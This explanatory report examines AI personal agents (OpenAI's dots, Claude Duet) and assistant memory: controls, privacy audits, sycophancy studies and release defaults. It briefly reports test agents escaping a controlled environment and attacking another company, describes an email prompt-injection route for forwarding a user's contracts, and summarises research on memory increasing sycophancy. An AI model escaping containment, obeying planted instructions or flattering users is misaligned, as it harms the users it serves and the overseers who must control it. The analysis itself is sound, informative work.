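OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference. Each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and has its own browser and computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the chat. The dots appear as fuzzy cartoon characters that users can name, and plugins connect them to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). The user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own.

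OpenAI first offered dots to "eligible" Pro and Business Premium users who were at least 18 and lived in supported markets. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were excluded. The release notes state this exclusion only for Pro, so Business Premium users there may have had access. Some American subscribers may also have been ineligible. Soha's *OpenAI dots ra mắt 2026 giúp ChatGPT tự động làm việc* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that only the $200 version of Pro qualified at first and that the $100 version would follow.

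For Enterprise customers, dots were a beta that was off until an administrator enabled it. Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots* reports the same for education and healthcare customers. Individuals have to create a dot themselves, in the desktop app or a desktop browser.

Dots stumbled a few times in live demonstrations at the launch, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) summed up the product with "Sure, seems safe." The sarcasm had a basis. In July, OpenAI's test agents had escaped a controlled environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and just before DevDay the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Dots therefore launched on the existing model.

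OpenAI said that users would one day be able to work with "a whole team of dots", but each subscription included only one at launch. The company was still testing specialist dots for companies, with its engineers and the customer together defining the tasks, tools and approval process. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* says a dot could already receive messages in the workplace apps Slack and Microsoft Teams, but The Indian Express expected this "shortly".

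OpenAI kept one of its promises within a month when, on 28 October, it began letting Pro users in the United States text their dots through iMessage or RCS, the newer standard for text messages on phones. The feature is in beta. The dot has the same memory and plugins there as in the ChatGPT app, so a user can start a project in the app and ask about it later by text. The dot can also text her first, with updates it judges relevant. It can exchange texts only with her, and OpenAI says the dot gets no access to her other conversations. Another company, Linq, sends and receives the messages, so one more business handles what the dot knows about her.

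### What a dot may do without being asked

A dot with no assigned work does what OpenAI calls "proactive research". It reads the connected apps but cannot send messages, change anything in an app, or control a browser or computer. OpenAI says a dot can, for example, investigate a software bug when somebody mentions it in Slack, or find an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval.

For assigned work, the limits depend more on the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which sort actions into those the dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may not take. The baker might let her dot update a spreadsheet, make it ask before it emails a customer, and block it from her payroll. According to Soha, users must still handle some sensitive steps themselves, such as changing a password.

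The read-only restriction also helps protect against malicious instructions in email, a threat that matters much more once an agent reads email unprompted. A stranger can email the agent instructions, such as to forward the user's contracts to another address. A chat assistant might never open that email, but a dot doing background research could. If the restriction holds, the dot can't forward anything during that research. The dot can do more during assigned work, when the user relies on her own rules and on safeguards that, TechRadar reports, pause or stop the dot if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. OpenAI's release notes don't include how often those safeguards succeed.

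Users can see which of a dot's jobs are in progress, scheduled or completed, and can open its computer to look at the work. With dreaming, ChatGPT users see only a summary of the result. Being able to check a dot's work helps only if users do it, and people will mostly want a dot so that they don't have to.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic opened a research preview of Duet on 21 October 2026. It is gradually admitting people from a waitlist open to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Anthropic says it designed Duet for professionals and small-business owners, but the preview excludes the Team and Enterprise plans, so a small firm that pays for Team can't use Duet yet.

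Duet runs on the model Claude Opus 5.5 and, like a dot, has its own cloud computer and browser. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026), Duet sends a short report every morning, then checks the connected apps every few hours and contacts the user if something needs her attention. An urgent email that arrives just after a check may wait until the next one. Users can tell Duet what to report and how often.

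Duet starts with the memory, connected apps and skills (instructions for repeatable tasks) from the user's Claude account. Dutchcowboys' *Claude Duet werkt zelfstandig terwijl jij iets anders doet* notes that Duet therefore has information about the user's current projects, the people she works with and her past discussions with Claude, so she doesn't have to explain her business again. But Claude's memory is on by default for these subscribers, so someone who never chose to turn it on could join the preview and find that Duet already has notes about her clients. Google had been more careful with Personal Intelligence, which required people to choose their connected apps again.

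In Anthropic's examples, Duet does more than write a morning summary. It can find unpaid invoices and draft the reminders, prepare and run a payroll, write follow-up emails from a customer database, or send out a contract for signature. In another example, the owner of several restaurants learns that wrong deliveries are rising unusually fast at one of them, and Duet looks into where the complaints come from.

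Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge urgency and is weaker at personal errands such as booking tickets, according to Rooprai's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. Misjudging urgency is a serious weakness because judging what needs attention is the main thing Duet adds to Claude. A user who has stopped reading her whole inbox because Duet reads it for her will find a missed deadline harder to notice than a false alarm.

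Anthropic's list of announcements, *Articles*, has a dozen items from 2 to 17 November, including new models and a tool for video meetings, but nothing about Duet. The preview had apparently not opened to more people by then.

### What needs approval and what doesn't

| | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Work without a request | Reads connected apps in the background and changes nothing | Writes a morning report and checks connected apps every few hours |
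| Actions that need approval | Depends on the user's rules | Sending a message, paying, signing a document, deleting something |
| Actions it will not take | Whatever the user blocks | Trading securities or moving money between financial accounts, even with approval |
| Passwords | It can use saved passwords, but the model doesn't see them | The model doesn't see passwords or sign-in tokens |
| Effect on plan limits | None in the first month; terms to follow | Background checks count toward the ordinary limits |

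Anthropic's fixed list protects people who wouldn't think to write rules, while OpenAI's approach gives more freedom to people who write their own. Duet's rule on moving money between accounts is the strictest in the table because even the account owner can't override it. Duet can buy things, but the user must approve each purchase. Link, one of the two payment services it works with, issues a virtual card so the real card number stays hidden.

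Duet also has rules about what it may tell others, according to *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet Personal Agent To Rival OpenAI Dots, Meta Muse*, a report from the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. Duet is designed to refuse any request to share the most sensitive details, such as credit card numbers. It may share other sensitive information, including health and personal finances, only if the user explicitly tells it to. Anthropic has promised to publish more about these protections later.

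Many actions are neither on Duet's approval list nor forbidden. Anthropic's "auto mode classifier", an automatic check that Claude also uses elsewhere, decides whether Duet can take them, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Suppose the baker asks Duet for a daily dashboard of sales by shop, and Claude's memory still lists a stall that she closed in the spring. Duet might assign some sales to the wrong place. It doesn't have to ask her, because it hasn't sent, paid, signed or deleted anything, and there is no reason for a check designed to stop dangerous actions to block a dashboard.

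Approval can miss memory errors too. If a café paid her in cash last week and she never recorded it, Duet may show her a correctly addressed payment reminder, and she will catch the mistake only if she remembers the cash. People who approve many such messages a day will probably read them less carefully over time, and neither company's rules can do much to prevent that.

### What the agents keep from their work

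An agent that works for weeks needs to store its goal and its progress as well as facts about its user. It also helps to store the method that worked last time and the user's corrections. The companies have documented some of these kinds of memory as product features, but have only claimed the others.

| What carries over | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and unfinished work | Documented: the dot continues toward a goal between conversations | Documented: work stays in one ongoing thread |
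| Facts about the user | Documented: the same memory in the app and in text messages | Documented: the memory of the user's Claude account |
| Procedures | Claimed: work done "the way you would do it" | Documented: the skills in the user's Claude account |
| Corrections | Claimed: the dot adapts to feedback | Documented for Claude's memory, which users can edit |

"Documented" here means that the company describes how the product works. It doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has tested it.

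The procedures show how much of this "learning" can come from the user. Since December 2025, people have been able to record the steps of a task as they do it in Chrome, and Anthropic says "Claude learns to repeat them". If the baker records how she enters her supplier's weekly prices, Claude gains a procedure it can repeat, but she is the one who worked it out.

Anthropic describes the agent's own notes in most detail for a different product, Claude Managed Agents, which developers use to build agents for their companies. *memory and dreaming for self learning agents* reproduces Anthropic's account of how the design changed. At first, an agent could leave notes in a file called CLAUDE.md, where the user sometimes wrote too. Anthropic then gave developers a memory tool with fixed commands and formats. As the models improved, Anthropic removed much of that structure and let the agent organize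 its memory as files, much as it would organize other work on a computer.

Developers can export these files and edit them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that a log records which agent wrote a memory and in which session, and that developers can return to an earlier version or remove content from the history. Several agents can use the same store at once, so a correction given to one can reach the others, but a wrong note can spread in the same way. The log should make the origin of a wrong note easy to find. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that Duet keeps its notes like this, so a Duet user may not be able to trace an error to its source.

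### Whether they improve with practice

OpenAI claims that dots get better at serving their users. Business Today reports that they can learn preferences and adapt to feedback over time, and The Indian Express repeats the company's statement that a dot learns from what users tell it. Neither report includes a measurement of this improvement. Dots had existed for only a month when OpenAI extended them to text messages, so there had been little time to observe long-term improvement.

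The claim could also be true without any on-the-job learning. If the baker tells her dot to send payment reminders on Tuesdays and leave out the exclamation marks, it has only stored two more of her preferences. It would have become better at the job itself if it had noticed that customers pay sooner when the reminder quotes their order number, and applied this to customers it had not yet written to.

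Anthropic's evidence for Managed Agents comes closer to this. Anthropic says that Netflix's agents keep insights that took several turns of a conversation to reach, and corrections that a person made partway through. Without memory, Netflix's staff would have to add these to the agents' instructions by hand. Anthropic also says that customers have used memory to speed up verification. If an agent needs twenty minutes to discover that two databases use different customer numbers, and its notes save the next agent that time, that is a lasting gain from experience. But Anthropic chose these customer stories, and they don't show how often a note was useless or wrong.

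The baker could easily mistake other changes for learning. OpenAI or Anthropic may replace the model behind the agent, as both often do, and the new model may write better reminders from the same notes. A plugin may start to supply data that it used to omit. The baker may also get better at giving instructions. She would see better work in each case, but she would need an experiment to find out whether the agent's notes had caused it.

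The scores in *Continual Learning Exam* can't settle the matter, because they don't separate what a system learned from what it could already do. A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and give the same new tasks to two copies of an agent, one with several months of notes and one with none. The tasks would have to be new because the agent could copy its earlier answers to old ones. A third copy with only facts about the user and the user's preferences would also help. If the first copy did no better than the third, that would mean the agent had learned about its user but had not improved at the work.

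Developers who use Managed Agents already have most of what they need for this, since they can restore an earlier version of the memory and run the same task again. OpenAI made a related comparison for ordinary ChatGPT memory, scoring three generations of the system on recall and preferences. It could also compare a dot that has worked for someone for six months with one the same person created that morning.

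## What users can see and control, and what memory does to answers

Developers who use Managed Agents can read an agent's memory, trace each note and restore an earlier version. Consumer assistants usually offer a page of remembered details, some ways to correct them and a switch to turn memory off. Companies such as Meta and xAI have told users that these controls put them in charge. Most of the evidence on how much control users actually have concerns ChatGPT, which has had memory the longest and lets users export their chats, which they can then share with researchers.

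### What the summary and the off switch leave out

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's memory summary a "high-level view". It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete. So a user who finds nothing about her divorce in either place can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of it.

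The "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but it doesn't delete the chat, file or email that the information came from.

Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, so if the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. Users whose settings include "Reference chat history" can turn that off separately. OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats to be deleted within 30 days, but keeps the chats themselves.

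Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops personalization but not every use of what the user has said before. OpenAI says the setting does not disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", and it makes a similar exception for temporary chats. Its help page gives no example. There could be good reasons for these exceptions, such as recognizing a threat that someone develops over several conversations.

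### Removing one fact completely

Suppose the vegetarian wants ChatGPT to lose every trace of her diet. Following OpenAI's instructions, she has to:

1. Delete the detail from the memory summary.
2. Delete the saved memory, if there is one, because ChatGPT stores it separately from the chat.
3. Delete the March chat about the dinner party, where she first mentioned her diet, and any other chat that mentions it, including archived ones.
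4. Delete any file in her ChatGPT library that mentions it.
5. Remove it from connected apps or disconnect them. In her case, that means the airline's email about her vegetarian meal.

She should also check her custom instructions, because OpenAI lists them as a source for memory but leaves them out of its list of places to clean up. Deletions can take time to reach the whole system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

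Finding the chats is hard. The sources under an answer can lead her to some of them, but only after ChatGPT has used those chats. Deleting the March chat also deletes the rest of her plans for the party. Disconnecting her email stops ChatGPT from reading it, but doesn't delete any conversation that already used one of her emails. ChatGPT also keeps updating its memory from past chats, so one chat she overlooked could put the fact back into memory.

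Most people won't need to remove information completely. Someone who has started eating fish, for example, can type a correction into the summary. Complete removal matters more for a diagnosis, or for the new address of someone who has left a violent partner. But users can't confirm that the information is gone, because neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete.

### Willison's objection, and what OpenAI changed

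In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, written six weeks after ChatGPT began drawing on all past chats, Willison (2025) described how the feature had interfered with his work. He had given ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to add a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of the photo and that he had previously mentioned being there.

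The sign was harmless, and ChatGPT removed it when he asked. In a second incident, he was testing whether a model could work out where he had taken a photo of his neighbourhood, and had to start again when he realized that it could get the answer from his earlier chats.

Willison objected mainly to the loss of control. He could read the old saved notes and delete any that weren't helpful, but he had no such list for the new memory. He often tries silly things with ChatGPT, and he didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his serious work.

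Using a prompt that another user had shared, Willison got ChatGPT to print some of its profile of him. The text covered his programming interests, cooking and love of pelicans. It also included statistics, such as the average length of his messages and the age of his account, and classed 25 percent of his recent messages as "good interaction quality" and 7 percent as "bad". Willison had worried that one conversation with a pretend Russian walrus might have too much influence, but he conceded that the details in the profile were fairly well chosen.

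He first guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats for relevant passages. Johann Rehberger's investigation persuaded him that it instead kept a detailed summary, updated it often and inserted it into every new chat. So a few technical users had worked out roughly how dreaming operated within six weeks of its release, more than a year before OpenAI explained it.

OpenAI has since dealt with much of what Willison complained about.

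| Complaint in May 2025 | Later control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Playful chats could influence serious ones | Project-only memory, August 2025 | The user has to sort chats into projects and choose this setting |
| Personal details turned up without explanation | Past chats as sources, January 2026; memory sources, May 2026 | The list may omit some factors |
| He couldn't open the profile and correct it | Memory summary, June 2026 | It shows the highlights, not everything ChatGPT can use |

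Project-only memory was almost exactly what he had asked for, and he added a note to his post to say so. The summary page only partly addresses his main objection, because he wanted to know what text went into the model's context and OpenAI offers a summary of it. The help page confirms that ChatGPT may use the name on a user's account, which was one item in the profile he printed.

Willison had also found that archiving a chat stopped it from influencing other chats. This no longer seems reliable, since OpenAI now tells people who want to remove a fact to check their archived chats too. He didn't mention temporary chats, which already ignored memory at the time and would have kept it from spoiling his experiment.

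### Two audits of saved memories

Outside researchers have used donated chats to measure how often ChatGPT saved things without being asked and how much of what it saved was sensitive. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under European privacy law. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covers 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whose chat histories ran to February 2026. Both teams looked for messages to the "bio" tool, which contain the notes ChatGPT saved, and then examined what the user had written just before.

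| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one memory | 65 of 80 | 766 of 1,057 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Saved without a request | 96% | 95% |
| Health information | About 4% | 41% under a very broad definition; about 4% for symptoms and stigmatized conditions |

The first result is well supported. Both teams searched users' messages for words such as "remember" or "save", so they will have missed a few requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam". But Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings and covered several languages, and they got almost the same figure from a very different group of people.

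The teams disagree about what the figure means. Zaman and Hoque see a stark mismatch with OpenAI's help page, where the company told users that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered. Dash and colleagues point out that OpenAI also said in the same documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so the practice was consistent with its policy. Their reading seems fairer. The result mainly shows how seldom people used the control that OpenAI put first in its announcements. Only 25 users in the smaller study ever asked ChatGPT to save or change a memory.

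The data are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's stated aim of keeping ChatGPT from proactively remembering sensitive information. Dash and colleagues found that 7 percent of memories, or about 144, contained information that European law specially protects, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. Users had requested only 84 memories of any kind. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories on its own. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 74 percent of a sample of 100.

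Of the users with any memories, 54 percent had at least one containing a detail that European law specially protects, and 35 percent had one about their health. About half of all memories described what the user wanted, felt or believed. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, which the law doesn't single out but many people would consider private.

Most of the memories in Zaman and Hoque's figure of 41 percent for health are what they call socio-demographic proxies, meaning a person's age, gender or occupation given as background to a medical question. Their software rated 82 percent of all memories as posing no privacy risk, so more than half of the memories counted as health must have received that rating. The health share is just under 4 percent if it includes only symptoms and stigmatized conditions, such as mental illness or drug use, which is close to what Dash and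 colleagues found.

The study's data also don't support its claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk medical details. The researchers rated about 3.6 percent of chats as high or extreme risk, and the same share of memories. Symptoms made up 16 percent of the health information in chats but only 4 percent of that in memories. The study's examples better illustrate a narrower problem, which is that a memory may not show when a symptom ended. For instance, when someone asks about a cough, ChatGPT notes that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

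Most of the memories were accurate. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's messages. It judged that 77 percent repeated or paraphrased what the person had said, 14 percent were reasonable inferences, and 9 percent had weak support or none. Some of that 9 percent probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana," which ChatGPT saved after a user asked for bands like Nirvana.

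Zaman and Hoque also tried ChatGPT themselves and found that the "Memory updated" notice did not always appear when ChatGPT saved something. They do not say how often it was missing, so this may have been rare, but the notice was the main way for users to learn of a new memory as it was saved.

Both audits cover only the old saved notes. Zaman and Hoque open with a quotation about dreaming and describe their subject as "background memory synthesis", but their data predate the June 2026 release and come from the tool ChatGPT used during conversations. Dreaming works outside the conversation, so an exported chat history may not show its profile in the same way. If it doesn't, the newer memory will be harder for outsiders to audit than the one it replaced.

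Dash and colleagues also built software that rewords a question to reveal less about the person asking, a precaution that needs no setting. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, nearly all the new versions revealed less, and roughly nine in ten still got a comparably useful answer. People can also reword questions by hand, though they lose the personal advice that memory exists to provide.

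### What users understand about memory

When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, it showed users a notice in the app, which *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) reproduces. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT now remembered more of their past chats, and ended with "Want to change what it knows about you? Just ask." The buttons were "Learn more", "Not now" and "Show me". OpenAI didn't mention a profile or include a button to turn the feature off.

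Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation. Others thought it fed their chats into the model's training. A third group more accurately described a system that summarizes what people say and picks out points to keep. Several admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, and one person wasn't sure it existed.

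So few interviews can't show how common each belief is. But the people interviewed were young and mostly university-educated, many in technical subjects, so older and less technical users are unlikely to understand memory much better. The first belief, which was correct before ChatGPT had memory, is the riskiest. Someone who still holds it thinks closing the chat is enough, so they have no reason to look for an off switch.

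The audits give an upper limit on the share of users who had memory off the whole time. In one study, 15 of the 80 users (19 percent) had no saved memories, and in the other, 291 of the 1,057 (28 percent) had none. The true shares are probably lower, because these groups also include people who had memory on but about whom ChatGPT saved nothing. Some users with saved memories may have turned memory off later.

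### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

Willison noticed the sign in his picture because it was out of place. People are much less likely to notice when memory makes an assistant take their side. Several groups of researchers have tested whether memory increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

After withdrawing the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model too eager to please. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because OpenAI admitted that its launch process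 had included no specific test for sycophancy.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only cases in which the forum had said yes. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

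Each model answered with no information about the user, then with a student's full chat history, and then with a short memory profile the researchers generated from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the chat history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
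| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

These effects are large for three of the models. The estimate for Gemini implies that a memory profile would raise the share of answers that found no fault with the user from under a third to about three quarters.

Knowing about the user may not have caused this. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, while the chat history didn't, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Three models also became more agreeable, Llama by 15 points, when given long conversations that had nothing to do with the student. How well a model had understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

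A second experiment, on politics, did find an effect in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how close each explanation was to their own views. Adding the chat history made no difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale. This experiment didn't test memory profiles.

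The profiles didn't come from any commercial product, because companies don't make their memory systems available for this kind of test. OpenAI or Google may build better profiles, or pair them with better instructions. The models also date from 2025, and the main assistants now use newer ones. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant increase, so the problem may be avoidable.

Later research suggests that writing memories can cause problems even apart from any instruction. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on questions with a correct answer after conversations in which the user had expressed a misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, models were more sycophantic with memory than when given the earlier chats themselves, and extracting the memories accounted for a substantial part of the increase. The paper proposes including the assistant's side of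 the conversation as one remedy, which hints at a cause. If a user insists that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and the assistant explains why it isn't, a note based only on the user's words records the mistake without the correction.

*PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory that may lead a model to flatter the user: a strong belief, a preference tied to their identity, and a claim to expertise. For example, a model might be less likely to point out a basic error in a user's plan if its memory says they are an experienced investor.

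The problem can also begin before anything is in memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes "persistent sycophancy", in which an agent accepts a user's claim, writes it down, and relies on it in a later chat where the original conversation isn't visible. Suppose the baker is annoyed and tells her agent that a café never pays on time, when it has been late once. If the agent agrees and makes a note, it may draft a stern reminder to the café months later. Unlike an ordinary flattering answer, the note can keep causing harm until someone deletes it.

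Personalization makes models worse in some respects but not others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalization made models more likely to validate users' feelings and to hedge. But it didn't make them more likely to accept the user's framing in stories from the same Reddit forum, and it made them less likely to do so in a set of open-ended questions.

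The evidence shows that a memory profile can make some models markedly more agreeable, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The companies could find out by running the same tests on their own systems with memory on and off.

### Training on chats is a separate choice

Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed feared that memory used their conversations to train the model. It doesn't, but companies may separately train on chats, and turning memory off doesn't prevent that.

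In ChatGPT, the setting that allows this is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is in the data controls, not with the memory settings. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which compared 28 privacy documents from six chatbot companies, says OpenAI and Microsoft may use the data unless the user opts out.

The same comparison found that Google and Meta reserved the right to train on chats without giving users a clear way to refuse. This may be out of date for Google, since the comparison cited a policy from 2024. Google now has a setting for training, called Keep Activity, that is separate from the one for memory, so Gemini users who want neither have to check both.

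Anthropic changed its policy most. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. On 28 August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow this. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up. Anthropic later postponed the new terms from 28 September to 8 October. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

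Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, said Anthropic could now use their data by default unless they actively opted out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* also calls the new system opt-out. The system could be both a choice and an opt-out if the pop-up asked everyone to confirm a choice but had training already switched on. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify the default setting.

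If users allow training, Anthropic also keeps their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. The change covered programming sessions in Claude Code on the same plans, but not workplace, government or education accounts. Individual subscribers had to decide whether to allow training by 8 October, two weeks before any of them could turn on Claude's memory. Someone who refused training in September and was offered memory in October could easily have thought Anthropic was asking the same question again.

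Users' choices about memory and training are independent. A ChatGPT user can turn memory off and still let OpenAI train on her chats, or keep memory on and refuse training. She can correct a memory whenever she likes, although removing every trace of it takes some work. Her choices about training affect only future training. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training, but deleting it doesn't change a model already trained on it.

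## The releases compared: pace, defaults and reasons for the staging

By the end of 2026, new free ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accounts in the United States had memory on by default. The three companies introduced this default in different ways. The table compares their main releases with those of Meta and xAI. "Europe" here means the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

| Feature | First release | Free users | Default at launch | Latest known default | Left out at first | What it draws on |
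|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | 13 February 2024, as a test | 5 September 2024 | On | Dreaming replaces them where it has arrived | Europe and South Korea | Notes made during chats |
| ChatGPT chat-history memory | 10 April 2025 | 3 June 2025, in a lighter form | On if memory was already on; opt-in in Europe | No change announced | Europe | Past chats; for subscribers, also files and Gmail since May 2026 |
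| Gemini chat memory | 13 August 2025 | 26 February 2026, outside Europe | On | On | Europe | Past Gemini chats |
| Gemini Personal Intelligence | 14 January 2026 | 17 March 2026, United States only | Opt-in | Opt-in | Every country except the United States | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search and other Google apps |
| Claude memory | 11 September 2025, for workplaces | 2 March 2026 | Opt-in | On for individuals and most new organizations | No region announced | Past chats; also Cowork tasks since August 2026 |
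| Meta AI memory | End of 2024 | Same time | On | On | Every country except the United States and Canada | One-to-one chats; also Facebook and Instagram data since January 2025 |
| Grok memory | April 2025 | No separate date | Apparently on | No change announced | European Union and United Kingdom | Chats with Grok |

### How long free users waited

The simplest measure of pace is the number of days from a feature's first release to its release to free users. This was 205 days for ChatGPT's saved memories, 54 for its chat-history memory, 172 for Claude's memory and 62 for Personal Intelligence. Each figure depends on which dates count as the start and end, and other choices are just as reasonable.

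| Feature | Days | Another way to count |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | 205 | 129 from the release to Plus subscribers; none for the free users in the first test |
| ChatGPT chat-history memory | 54 | More than 420 until free users could get dreaming |
| Claude memory | 172 | 130 from the release to Max subscribers |
| Gemini Personal Intelligence | 62 | More than 75 for free users outside the United States |

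The first row is odd because OpenAI included some free users in its February 2024 test. The second row counts only the lighter version. The Claude figure starts with the release to Team customers, whose employers were paying. The Gemini figure ends with Google's announcement for the United States. Android Authority reported that free users elsewhere were still waiting in April.

In date order the waits were 205, 54, 172 and 62 days, which is weak evidence that they were getting shorter. The later wait is shorter in four of the six possible pairs, but 9 of the 24 possible orders of these numbers would show at least as much of a decline, so chance alone would produce such a pattern more than a third of the time. The decline is harder to see when two other Gemini releases are included. Free users waited 114 days for Saved info and 197 for chat memory, which makes the full sequence 205, 114,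 54, 197, 172 and 62.

The features also differ too much for a trend to mean much. A list of notes, a background profile and a search through someone's email have little in common except that the companies call them personalization. And the companies watched each other, so their releases aren't independent.

The intervals measure how long people had to wait if they weren't willing to pay. Releasing a feature to subscribers first reduces the number of people who have it, but hardly limits who can get it. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so anyone in a supported country who wanted chat-history memory in April 2025 could get it the same day by subscribing.

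### From notes to profiles, and from chats to bank accounts

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each began with a simple feature, either a list of notes or a search that the user had to request, and later added a system that automatically gathers information from many chats. The second feature followed the first by about fourteen months at OpenAI, about nine at Google and one at Anthropic, between August and September 2025.

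The later companies could see from ChatGPT roughly how automatic memory worked and that people would accept it. So in 31 days, a Claude user on a Team plan went from an assistant that couldn't look at old conversations to one that wrote a daily summary of them, a more abrupt change than the industry as a whole went through.

Anthropic has since gone back to having Claude write memories during the conversation. The companies agree that users shouldn't have to ask for each memory, but they don't all agree that a background process is best.

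The assistants have also gained access to more sources, from chats to email and files and then to more sensitive records. According to OpenAI's release notes, Pro users in the United States could connect bank accounts to ChatGPT from May 2026, and Plus users could add a credit report in September. In October OpenAI offered connections to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on every plan. Anthropic released a similar finance feature to paying Claude users in the United States in November, according to its release notes.

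The companies have expanded what assistants can look up faster than what they remember. An assistant that is allowed to read a source doesn't always save what it finds there. Claude, for example, has a rule against saving anything from chats that use a linked bank account.

### Whether defaults moved from opt-in to on

Memory has increasingly been on by default, but only Anthropic clearly changed an existing chat-memory feature from off to on by default. In October 2025, individual Claude subscribers had to turn memory on themselves. By August 2026, it was on by default for them and for free users. Google and Meta had their versions on by default from the start, and xAI apparently did too.

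ChatGPT is probably not a second case, because its saved memories seem to have been on by default. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* (2025) describes them as opt-in, but OpenAI wrote at the time about users who had "opted out of memory", which makes sense only if memory started on. The two audits of exported chats also suggest that it did. About three quarters of the people in them had saved memories, although very few had ever asked ChatGPT to save anything. It is unlikely that so many of them had turned on memory in the settings and then never used it on purpose.

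The default setting changed less than what it covered. ChatGPT's memory changed from a list of notes to a profile, which a count of settings that moved from "off" to "on" would not show.

OpenAI made an exception in Europe, where it asked ChatGPT users before turning on chat-history memory, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025).

Sensitive topics are another exception in Claude, which leaves them out of memory unless the user turns on a separate setting.

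ChatGPT and Gemini both need permission to use connected apps, but that permission can be broad. ChatGPT's default setting for connected apps is now "Allow low-risk actions". A user who connects a source agrees once, and ChatGPT can then consult it whenever it seems relevant.

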